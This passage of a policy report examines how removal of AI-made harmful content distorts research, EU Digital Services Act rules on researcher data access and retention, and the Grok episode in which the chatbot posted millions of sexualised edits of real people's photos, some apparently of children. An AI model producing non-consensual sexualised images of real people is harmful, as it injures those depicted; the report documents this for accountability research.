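Researchers found that 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, only slightly more than the share of other tweets. The removal rate was 29 percentage points higher for scams than for neutral tweets, and 17 points higher for adult content. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of the hateful tweets, which is the part of the loss that the company certainly caused. Users may have deleted many of the other missing tweets themselves.

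A project like this would be hard to repeat on X today because it depended on the wide access to public data that Twitter offered before its sale in late 2022. To comply with the platform's terms, Tonneau and colleagues published the tweets' identification numbers and labels without the text, so other researchers can retrieve only the tweets that are still on X.

Studies of older removals depend on someone having made a copy at the time. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) draws on nearly 39 million messages surrounding 25 moderation actions on Reddit, including bans of whole communities. The researchers could assemble these messages because public archives already existed for Reddit and for Voat, a rival site to which some banned users moved.

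### How removal distorts a later count

If the posts that disappear differ from those that remain, counting the remaining ones gives the wrong answer. Statisticians call this survivorship bias.

Suppose users publish 1,000 posts, of which 200 are harmful. The platform removes 60% of the harmful posts, and 10% of the others disappear because the platform removes them by mistake or users delete them. That leaves 80 harmful posts and 720 harmless ones. A researcher who collects the posts later would report that 10% are harmful, when the true figure was 20%.

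The error depends on the difference between the removal rates for harmful and harmless posts. In every row of the table below, 200 of the 1,000 posts are harmful and the platform removes 10% of the harmless ones.

| Harmful posts removed | Harmful posts left | All posts left | Harmful share the researcher reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 900 | 20.0% |
| 30% | 140 | 860 | 16.3% |
| 60% | 80 | 800 | 10.0% |
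| 90% | 20 | 740 | 2.7% |
| 99% | 2 | 722 | 0.3% |

When both groups disappear at the same rate, the estimate is correct even though 100 posts are missing. At a removal rate of 99%, the researcher would conclude that the harm barely exists.

The speed of removal has a similar effect, even when the platform removes the same posts in the end. Suppose the researcher collects each post one day after publication, and the platform will eventually remove the same 60% of harmful posts and 10% of the others. If it has made half of those removals by then, 140 of the remaining 900 posts are harmful, or 15.6%. If it has made all of them, the harmful share is 10%.

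This can hide a growing problem. Suppose that the next year 300 of every 1,000 posts are harmful, perhaps because a new image tool makes them easier to produce, while the platform raises its removal rate from 60% to 85%. The researcher now finds 45 harmful posts among 675, or 6.7%. The measured share has fallen by a third even though harmful posting has risen by half.

The 6.7% figure is correct as a measure of how much harmful material a person would come across on the platform today, and the removals leave users better off. But it's a poor guide to how many people somebody has targeted, or how often an AI tool produces abusive images, and a regulator needs those figures when deciding whether to act against the tool's developer.

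A researcher who knows the removal rates can correct the count. In the first example, dividing the 80 surviving harmful posts by the 40% that survive gives the original 200. When nearly all the posts have been removed, though, a small error in the removal rate causes a large error in the estimate. If two harmful posts remain and the platform reports removing 99%, the estimate is 200, but if the real rate was 98%, the correct estimate is 100. The researcher also has to trust the platform's judgement of which posts were harmful, and can't check it without seeing the removed ones.

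The Twitter audit is a real case where the bias was small. About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. In its full sample, hateful tweets disappeared about 2.6 percentage points more often than others, so someone who started collecting five months late would have measured roughly 0.28%. The same delay would have distorted an estimate for scams much more. If about 18% of ordinary tweets had disappeared, a removal rate 29 points higher would have made scams look about a third rarer than they were. Unequal losses are therefore a bigger problem for this kind of research than high overall losses. But a victim who needs one particular post is no better off if other kinds of posts disappear at the same rate.

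### Sexual deepfakes of European politicians

Few studies of deepfakes have checked everyone in a defined group. Shultz (2026) did so in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a study for the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. In July 2026 he searched for the names of 5,872 members of national parliaments, from all 27 EU countries, on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography and other non-consensual sexual material. He found 138 women and nine men, or about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. As a test, he also searched for 100 invented names, and the only matches were seven that belonged to real adult performers.

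The count of 147 covers several kinds of exposure. Rochel (2026) reported in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* that the searches led directly to fake sexual images or videos of 38 politicians. Others appeared on pages that combined their photographs and biographies with a link to a nudify tool, or in search records whose original content was no longer there.

One group of those records came from CFake, the deepfake site that US authorities seized in June. More than a month later, Shultz found 47 records from the site in Google's index by searching through a programming interface. An ordinary Google search did not bring them up, according to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026). A casual searcher would probably have missed them, but someone with modest technical skills could have found them.

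In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in late September with the 720 members of the European Parliament and 200 websites. CFake still produced results for ten members, nearly four months after its seizure. In all, they found 50 members affected, 46 of them women. Eight had fake sexual images online at the time, while 37 had search records that led to nothing they could find.

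These leftover records keep a politician's name attached to a pornographic site, which can hurt her reputation and remind her of the abuse. Once the content has been taken down, researchers can't tell from the record what the page contained, or even whether it ever showed a deepfake, because some sites use politicians' names simply to attract search traffic.

The timing of an audit also affects its result. Shortly before Agora published its first report, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office seized eight of the sites in the study, which ended the exposure of 19 of the 147 politicians. If the researchers had checked only live pages a few weeks later, they would have missed whatever those sites had published. In 2024, American researchers told members of Congress about the deepfakes they had found, and most of the imagery soon came down, according to The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted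 by ai generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). Telling them was plainly the right thing to do for the people shown, but it left later researchers with less to re-examine.

### The missing loss rate for AI-made content

None of these studies measured how much AI-made content disappears, or how quickly. Comparing the 37 members in the European Parliament audit who had empty search records with the eight who had live images would not give a reliable figure, because a member could fall into both groups and some of the empty records may never have led to a deepfake. The researchers also chose not to download any images, so they cannot go back and check.

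Identifying the AI-made posts is also difficult. In the national audit, Shultz noted that a few of the live images might have come from ordinary photo editing. Platforms have better information, but they don't share all of it. Bekavac and Mayer noticed that Instagram sends users' browsers data fields whose names suggest that the platform has detected AI-made content, and that Meta's research tool omits them.

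The likely losses also differ so much by harm and by website that a single rate would not be very informative. Twitter's high removal rate for adult content suggests that sexual deepfakes on large platforms disappear faster than most posts, and the new legal deadlines should widen the gap. On a site dedicated to deepfakes, the pictures may stay up for years and then all disappear at once when the police seize the site. Harmless AI-made videos probably stay up as long as similar videos made without AI.

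Until someone measures these differences, studies of deepfakes that are still online need careful reading. For example, the view counts that Rijsbosch and colleagues reported for political deepfakes cover only posts that had not been removed. Removed posts might have had fewer views, because platforms caught them early, or more, because popular posts attract complaints.

A platform could calculate the loss rate from its own records, since it knows which posts it labelled as AI-made, which of those are gone, and whether it or the user removed them. Outsiders cannot calculate it from the EU's public database of moderation decisions, because the database doesn't show how many AI-made posts stayed up.

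## Can researchers and auditors obtain removed content under the EU's Digital Services Act?

Platforms' records could show how much AI-made content disappears, and Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a way to request data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers may request removed posts. But the DSA does not require a platform to keep those posts until somebody requests them, and a disputed request can take almost eight months.

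Many services that matter for sexual deepfakes fall below the threshold of 45 million monthly users. The seized deepfake site CFake, for example, had far fewer views than that each month, let alone users.

Article 40 contains two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers data that the public can see on the service. Article 40(4) covers non-public data and is open only to researchers vetted by a national authority.

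### Public data, and the duty to delete it

Article 40(12), as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, requires a platform to give researchers data that is "publicly accessible in their online interface", in real time where technically possible. Researchers apply directly to the platform. They need not work for a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU. These are harms to society that arise from a service's design or use, such as the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence or damage to elections. *Leitfaden Art 40 DSA*, a guide from the Austrian regulator KommAustria, counts visible posts, reactions, shares, comments and aggregated reach as public data.

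Once a platform takes a post down, the post leaves the interface and researchers can no longer obtain it by this route. Bekavac and Mayer point out that researchers cannot retrieve any Stories or live streams, because these vanish before Meta's and TikTok's research tools would list them. Meta's tool also omits age-restricted posts on the ground that they are not publicly accessible. A sexual deepfake behind an age restriction could therefore be missing from the tool while adults can still view it.

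Researchers who collect a post before it is removed may not be allowed to keep it. Meta periodically sends them lists of items that are no longer valid. They must delete their copies and certify the deletion, or Meta suspends their access. TikTok's terms require researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days, delete whatever the research tool no longer returns, and certify the deletion if asked. An earlier version of the terms set the interval at 15 days, according to UCSB DREAM Lab's *The TikTok API*.

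If a team collects 1,000 TikTok videos on 1 March and 60 are gone by the end of the month, the team must delete its copies of those 60, whether TikTok removed them as illegal deepfakes or their owners deleted them. At the rate of loss Bekavac and Mayer measured on TikTok, a team could lose nearly a quarter of its collection this way within weeks.

The duty has a reasonable purpose, since someone who deletes an embarrassing video would not want university databases to keep it. But the platforms do not tell researchers why an item disappeared, so researchers could not separate moderated posts from other missing posts even if the contract allowed it. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *TikTok just announced the data it’s willing to share. What’s missing?* reports that Sukrit Venkatagiri, then at the University of Washington, argued that TikTok's rule makes violations harder to document.

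### How to apply for non-public data

A researcher could obtain a post that the platform has already removed only under Article 40(4). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, sets out the detailed procedure. A Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the DSA, approves a "vetted researcher" to receive specified data for one project.

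Article 40(8) of the DSA sets seven conditions for researchers who apply for data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. They must show that they can keep the data secure, that they need the data and the time frame they ask for, and that the research concerns systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. They must also commit to publishing the results free of charge. According to *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a set of answers from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, a journalist with no research affiliation cannot qualify, but a civil-society group that does scientific research may.

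Each application covers one platform, so a team that wants to follow the same deepfake across Instagram, TikTok and X must file three, and every member must meet the conditions in each. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that the team must also first consider whether public data would be enough. This is probably the easiest part of the application for a study of removed posts, because those posts are no longer public.

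The team applies through an EU website to the coordinator in its own country or the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The coordinator in the platform's country always decides. For most of the largest platforms, that is Coimisiún na Meán, which accepts documents only in English or Irish.

If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which obliges the platform to provide the data. The request specifies when access must begin and end, and how the platform must provide it. The platform might send files over a secure connection, or researchers might have to work in a secure processing environment, a computer system where they can analyse the data but not take them away. A coordinator would probably insist on such an environment for sexual deepfakes. The environment's operator must give each researcher an individual login and keep logs of access.

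The platform then has 15 days to ask for a change to the request. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request, such as offering different data. The coordinator has 15 days to decide.

A platform that disagrees with the decision can ask for mediation within five working days. The coordinator may decline to take part. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days from the platform's request to choose a mediator and begin, and the mediation can then last up to 40 working days. The platform pays for the mediation. If the mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

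A platform can also go to court. If it thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data at all, it may have to use the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson. A researcher whose application the Irish regulator refuses has 14 days to request a review, under the Law Reform Commission's text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009).

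Even a team that is granted access cannot show the data to a journal's reviewers or use them for a second project. Anyone who joins the team later needs a new application. These limits make sense for intimate images, but they make the team's findings hard to check.

### An early refusal

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an application that came close to asking for removed content. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities wanted to study paid political promotion on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool did not supply properly, and for some non-public data, including TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines and content that users had reported. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened.

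The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. The proof that the researchers worked at their universities was in the wrong language. More seriously, the team had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames it asked for, shown that it could keep the data secure, demonstrated its independence from commercial interests, or explained what it would publish given the data-protection concerns.

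The researchers applied before much of the official guidance came out, so later applicants should be able to avoid some of these mistakes. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They treated the application like one for research funding, and they now advise others to treat it as a legal procedure and involve the university's lawyers, data-protection officer and security staff from the start. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, so a less specialised team would probably struggle more.

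The timing of the team's application also shows why retention matters. Posts that TikTok removed in December 2024 had been gone for about ten months when the team applied and about 14 months when the refusal came. Even if TikTok had kept removed posts for a year, it would have had none from that December to hand over by then. Part of the delay arose because nobody could apply before October 2025, and a team studying an election today could apply much sooner.

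### What the rules provide for removed posts

The 2025 Regulation was clearly written with the expectation that researchers would ask for removed posts. Recital 13 includes "archives or repositories documenting moderated content, including accounts" among its examples of data that researchers can request. Recitals explain a law's purpose but do not create duties by themselves.

An archive "documenting" moderated content could contain the posts themselves or only a log of decisions about them. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the Regulation defines "data", and argues that platforms use this gap to narrow the term to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. A platform could then offer monthly totals to a researcher who had asked for images. The researcher would have good grounds to object, because the Irish regulator's guidance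 allows requests for any type of data that meets the conditions.

Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, which would help an applicant find out whether an archive of removed posts exists. The catalogues do not have to be complete, and an applicant can ask for data they omit. In a September 2026 lecture, the social scientist Katrin Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial, according to notes by Bruns (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

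When a platform objects that it has no access to the requested data, the coordinator has to examine under Recital 21 whether the objection is justified, "for example by the non-existence of the requested data". Under Article 12, the coordinator must also consider whether the lack of access is permanent or temporary. A platform may be able to recover a file it has encrypted. If it has erased a picture, it can prove that the lack of access is permanent, but it must still suggest an alternative, which might be its record of who reported the picture and what the platform decided.

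Recital 29 and Article 15(3) bar platforms from imposing refresh or deletion requirements that could hinder the research, unless the reasoned request includes them. This is the opposite of the approach in Meta's and TikTok's contracts for public data. If TikTok gave a vetted researcher 1,000 videos and later removed 60 of them, the researcher could normally keep all 1,000 until the project's own deletion date. The coordinator can still require deletion, and it must consider the applicant's plans for storing and destroying the data before deciding how to grant access.

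Neither Article 40 of the DSA nor the 16 articles of the Regulation require a platform to retain content. They set no minimum period for keeping removed posts, and they do not require a platform to stop deleting them when a researcher applies. While the coordinator considers the application, it has no express power to order the platform to hold the data.

Vetted researchers therefore have a right only to what the platform still has. A platform that erases removed posts after 30 days does not breach Article 40, but it will have less to disclose than one that keeps them for a year. Platforms have other reasons to keep posts, including the DSA's six-month period for complaints, but posts kept for one purpose cannot automatically be used for research. The EU's terrorist-content rules, for example, do not list research among the permitted uses of retained material.

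Researchers might avoid part of the problem by requesting content that a platform has yet to remove. Instead of the deepfakes removed last spring, for example, a team could request those the platform removes in the three months after access begins. The Regulation does not expressly rule this out, and the platform would know what to hand over before it erased anything. This could work well for measuring how common a harm is, but it would not help someone investigating an event that has already happened.

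### The 233-day clock

Suppose a team applies on day 0, the coordinator takes all the time it is allowed, and the platform objects at every stage. At five working days a week, 80 working days are 112 calendar days, ignoring public holidays. The two 15-day periods are already in calendar days.

| Stage | Longest time allowed | Calendar days since the application |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator decides and sends the request | 80 working days | 112 |
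| Platform objects | 15 days | 127 |
| Coordinator decides on the objection | 15 days | 142 |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 149 |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days | 177 |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 233 |

This total is neither a typical wait nor the longest possible one. If the platform does not object, the team could have the data soon after day 112. But the coordinator can extend the first period in justified cases, the platform gets a "reasonable period" to provide the data, and a court case could add much more time. The total also excludes the time the team spends preparing its application. Goanta and Iamnitchi waited 114 calendar days for their refusal, so the estimate for the first stage is realistic.

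Other retention laws set periods of 90 days, 180 days and one year, which are useful for comparison, though none of those laws requires a platform to keep sexual deepfakes of adults for EU researchers. For each period, the next table shows the earliest removal date for which a platform would still hold the posts if it always erased them at the end of the period.

| How long the platform keeps removed posts | If access begins on day 112 | If access begins on day 233 |
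|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Posts removed 22 days after the application | Posts removed 143 days after the application |
| 180 days | Posts removed 68 days before the application | Posts removed 53 days after the application |
| One year | Posts removed 253 days before the application | Posts removed 132 days before the application |

With 90-day retention, the platform would have erased every post that prompted the study before the coordinator had to decide. With 180-day retention, a team that met no objection could see posts removed in roughly the two months before it applied. But a platform that objected and went to mediation could delay access until those posts had expired too. Mediation begins on day 177, when a post removed on the day of the application has three days left before it is erased.

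A one-year retention period would outlast the whole access procedure by about four months. A team would have to notice the problem, find funding and get its university's approval within those four months, which is possible but tight. A rule that suspended deletion when a researcher applied would help more than another few months of retention.

### No approvals by mid-September 2026

By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications from researchers through this route, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The main topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Commission, the coordinators and the platforms met that day to prepare for the first reasoned requests.

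Almost four months later, coordinators had not approved any application under Article 40(4), according to Bruns's notes on Weller's lecture of 16 September. By then, the ordinary 80-day period had run out for all 49 applications, even allowing for a few public holidays. Coordinators may have refused some and extended the time for others. Weller also said that applications go through several rounds of questions before coordinators consider them for approval.

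The lack of approvals could reflect a new procedure, inexperienced applicants and overworked regulators, and approvals may rise quickly once a few requests succeed. Without any approvals, no platform had yet needed to answer a reasoned request for removed posts. We can therefore only infer from the legal text how coordinators will treat an objection that the content no longer exists.

The Commission has enforced the public-data rules more actively. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data. The fine also covered the deceptive design of X's blue checkmark and its lack of advertising transparency, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On*, so the total does not show how large a fine for obstructing researchers alone would be. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that,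 in the Commission's view, platforms may not use prices to restrict research, refuse researchers because of their location or affiliation, or use contracts to ban scraping (the automated collection of data from web pages).

Researchers could use the same reasoning against the clauses that require them to delete posts, because those clauses also restrict research by contract. The argument is weaker here than for scraping, because Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data and a platform can reply that removed posts no longer qualify.

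In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The companies can respond before any final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Better public-data tools would let researchers collect more posts before removal, but would not restore posts already removed.

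### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

In August 2026 the Commission added OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Weller found the label odd. ChatGPT can search the web, and the DSA has no separate category for very large AI services, so the search-engine category was the one available.

The designation could matter a great deal for evidence of AI-enabled harms because researchers can now apply for data that OpenAI holds about ChatGPT. Previously, Article 40 mainly reached the services where people post deepfakes. The ChatGPT data might include parts of the generation record, such as prompts and outputs that the company blocked. A study could compare what people tried to make with what later appeared on a social platform, though it would need a separate application for each company.

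OpenAI could object that the designation covers ChatGPT's search function and not its image generator. The researcher could answer that Article 40 refers to risks from the design, functioning or use of the service, and that both functions are part of the same product. Neither argument is obviously right. Either way, the designation does not require OpenAI to keep prompts or images for researchers. It also does not cover smaller image tools, including most of those made to digitally undress people.

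### What auditors can see

Auditors can request removed content without going through vetting. Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its DSA duties, and the company must provide access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer questions. To test moderation, an auditor can ask for a sample of removed posts, compare each with the company's stated reason for removing it, and count the mistakes.

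Auditors get much stronger access than researchers do, without an 80-day wait. But Article 37 does not require the company to keep removed posts for auditors either. Suppose a company removes posts at an even rate through the year and the auditor draws a sample on the last day. If the company keeps removed posts for 90 days, the auditor can sample only the last quarter of the year's removals. If it keeps them for 180 days, the auditor can sample about half. The auditor could avoid this problem by sampling every month, if the company appoints the auditor early enough.

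Sampling only late removals could make a company's moderation look better or worse than it was. If moderators made many mistakes during a wave of deepfakes in February but improved by December, the February posts would be gone and only the decision records would remain.

Auditors must also protect confidential information, and the platform is their client. Their published reports give conclusions about compliance and do not make removed content available to anyone else. A victim, defendant or academic gains little direct evidence from an audit, though a critical report might prompt a regulator to investigate.

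Under Article 40(1), regulators (the Commission and the coordinator in the platform's country) can demand data without approving a research project. They may use the data only to check compliance, so they cannot simply pass removed posts to a university team.

### Millions of decisions without the posts

Platforms record their decisions in the public DSA Transparency Database by filing the statements of reasons that they send to users. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353.12 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day.

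The records cover the type of content, the restriction the platform applied, the legal or contractual ground, the timing, and whether the platform used automation. They do not include the post itself, and platforms must not submit personal data. The rule is sensible for a public database, since a deepfake of a real person is personal data and publishing it there would repeat the harm.

The database also depends on what platforms choose to report. Trujillo and colleagues compared it with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with X's data the most inconsistent. They also found that the database's structure did not fully suit the platforms' reporting needs, which probably explains some of the problems better than evasion does. Their data date from late 2023 and early 2024, and reporting may have improved since.

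The database is most useful to vetted researchers as a guide to what to request. If it shows that a platform removed 20,000 items under a relevant category in March, a team can ask for a random sample of 500 instead of the whole archive, which is easier to justify as proportionate. The team could also compare the sample with the corresponding records to estimate how often the platform described its decisions accurately, which nobody can do from the database alone.

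### Britain and the United States

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government make regulations requiring online services to give researchers information about online safety. Any right of access depends on those regulations. Meanwhile, researchers have lost some of their old tools. X, then called Twitter, ended free academic access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, a year later. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) warns of a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and researchers' ability to produce it. She is the lead author of a report for a taskforce funded by a British public research programme, so she is arguing for reform as well as describing the problem.

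The United States has no general federal law that entitles researchers to platform data, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not give them that right either. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would create a route for vetted researchers similar to the EU's, but Congress has not passed it.

According to Bruns's notes, vetted researchers do not have to be based in the EU, so British and American academics can apply under Article 40. Their research must still concern risks in the EU. An American team could therefore request removed deepfakes of members of the European Parliament more easily than those of members of Congress.

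## What happened to the evidence when Grok was used to undress people in images?

The EU's website for researchers to apply for data was two months old when large numbers of X users started asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X at the time. A team that applied for data at the end of December 2025 could have waited until April for a first decision. Outsiders therefore know about the episode mostly from public posts that a few groups collected within days.

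### From the edit button to the restrictions

xAI had let users of Grok's own website generate adult content since August 2025, in what it called "Spicy Mode". On X the chatbot has a public account, and during December users increasingly replied to other people's photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly.

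Late in December Musk announced one-click image editing on X, and on 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Some of the women shown were actresses or musicians, but others appeared to be ordinary users. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote under a picture of herself.

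*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January, Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". A chatbot's post is generated text, so it is weak evidence of what anyone at the company knew. Musk warned the same day that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X said it removed illegal material and suspended accounts. Suspending a user also takes down that user's request, which shows who asked for the picture and in what words.

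X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ). On 14 January, it announced measures to stop the Grok account's "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing", according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). In AI Forensics' samples, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

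### Four counts of the same flood

Researchers and journalists gathered data on the images while most of them were still online. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) draws on 20,000 images collected for AI Forensics on 2 January. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted one day's output. The New York Times used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects X posts. The largest estimate is in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit.

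| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Finding | Sexualised images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | No estimate |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | One day's posts | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | 525,000, from 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million | About 8,300 |
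| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised images of anyone, or 3 million | About 11,400 |

The hourly rates differ by less than a factor of two, which is fairly close given that the counts' periods and definitions differed. The Times counted only women and meant its figure to be conservative.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew its 20,000 images at random from about 4.6 million. An AI tool classified 12,995 of them as photorealistic sexualised images of people, which gives an estimate of about 3 million in the full set. The tool's F1 score, which falls when it flags the wrong images or misses the right ones, was 95%. Random sampling error alone would change the estimate by only about 30,000 either way.

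The definition of "sexualised" matters much more. The study counted images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, so an ordinary beach picture could qualify. It did not capture the prompts or the original photographs, so the researchers could not tell how many people had consented or how many of the originals were already sexualised. The study therefore supports the claim that Grok produced three million sexualised images, but not that it undressed three million people without consent.

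The estimate for children is less precise. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Red Hot Cyber reports that the study also estimated about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, which are not included in the 23,000.

Bouchaud's collection was not a random sample, and Bouchaud explicitly makes no claim that the findings apply beyond it. Collection began on 2 January, so it missed anything that had disappeared before then, although most of the content was still online. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to classify each person's apparent age, sex and clothing, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the figures for clothing and sex. The model classified people in 2% of the images, about 400, as 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed those images by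 hand and found 30 girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the collection. The other study found 0.5%, but its definitions were different, and Bouchaud's dates ended just as the surge began.

AI Forensics also collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, which the larger study lacked. At least a quarter of them requested images. About 95% of the posts were replies, nearly all by someone other than the person who wrote the original post. Bouchaud could therefore quote the prompts and describe how men in the comments responded to a teenager's harmless request about her own photograph with sexual and degrading requests.

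### What the groups kept, and how they handled images of children

The Center for Countering Digital Hate reviewed suspected images of children by hand to confirm that the person was clearly under 18, and took steps to avoid opening child sexual abuse material. It later went back to the 101 images, so it must have kept the posts' addresses or something equivalent. AI Forensics documented the outputs involving minors but did not publish them. It also analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity, and flagged suspected images of minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that reports such material to platforms under the DSA.

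Laws against possessing such images make this caution necessary, but it leaves open how many of the images were criminal, which only someone with legal authority to examine them could settle. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the 23,000 figure as a minimum count of child sexual abuse images. The original study gives it as an estimate of sexualised images that appear to show children, some of which may not be criminal. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British body that classifies such material for the police, found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum whose users boasted of using Grok (*AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says*, 2026). As of 8 January, it had found nothing so clearly illegal from the chatbot on X (Bloomberg, *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says*,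 2026). The two findings are compatible, since the Foundation may not have seen the worst pictures on X.

### How quickly the images went

On the return visit on 15 January, only 29 of the 101 images of children were still public in posts on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. The other 72 had disappeared within 7 to 17 days of being posted. Such figures for the loss of AI-made content are rare. Grok's own account had posted the images, so X or xAI probably removed most of the missing ones. This would be harder to infer for posts by ordinary users.

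A researcher who began counting on 15 January would have estimated about 6,700 sexualised images of children instead of 23,000. The sample is small and contains only images of children, which X had most reason to remove quickly, so the removal rate is weak evidence about pictures of adults.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that anyone with an image's direct web address could still open it after the post was removed. So X had not yet deleted those files, but it had not secured them either. A sealed hold would have kept the files and disabled the links.

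### The Commission's retention order

On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its Grok records. By the end of that day, Grok had posted all 4.6 million images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as a preventive measure, since the Commission had not yet opened an investigation of Grok.

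The likely legal basis is Article 72 of the DSA, which allows the Commission to monitor very large platforms and make them retain documents it considers necessary for assessing compliance. The article requires no formal investigation first, so the Commission could act within days. The Commission can then ask X for access to the documents, according to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis.

The January 2026 order extended an older one. On 17 January 2025 the Commission told X to preserve documents about future changes to its algorithms until 31 December 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*. EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under Digital Services Act* describes these as "internal documents and information" on the recommender algorithms, which choose the posts that users see. The older order would have covered Grok's image editing only indirectly, if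 at all. It was also due to end eight days before the Commission announced the extension. Unless the Commission had already extended it, X was under no Commission retention order during the first week of January 2026, when the number of undressing images was near its peak.

It is uncertain whether the 2026 order protects the pictures and prompts. CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* describes the order as covering all data related to Grok, which would ordinarily include prompts and outputs. The Commission would also need examples to judge how well X limited the spread of illegal images. But the spokesman's phrase was "internal documents and data", and a picture that Grok posted publicly is not obviously internal. Article 72 also refers to documents. A company that wanted to delete the images could plausibly argue from this wording that the order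 doesn't cover them, and could also cite the privacy of the people shown.

The Commission's order covers the company's records more clearly. Messages about the launch of the edit button, safety tests, complaint figures and decisions about restrictions are plainly internal documents relating to Grok. The order less clearly covers records from Grok's separate app and website, because it was addressed to X, and in January AI Forensics considered those services to be outside the DSA.

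The order expires on 31 December 2026 unless the Commission renews it. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the investigation as open and mentions no renewal. Letting the order lapse while the case continues would be strange, though the Commission announced its last extension only after the previous end date had passed.

### Investigations and lawsuits

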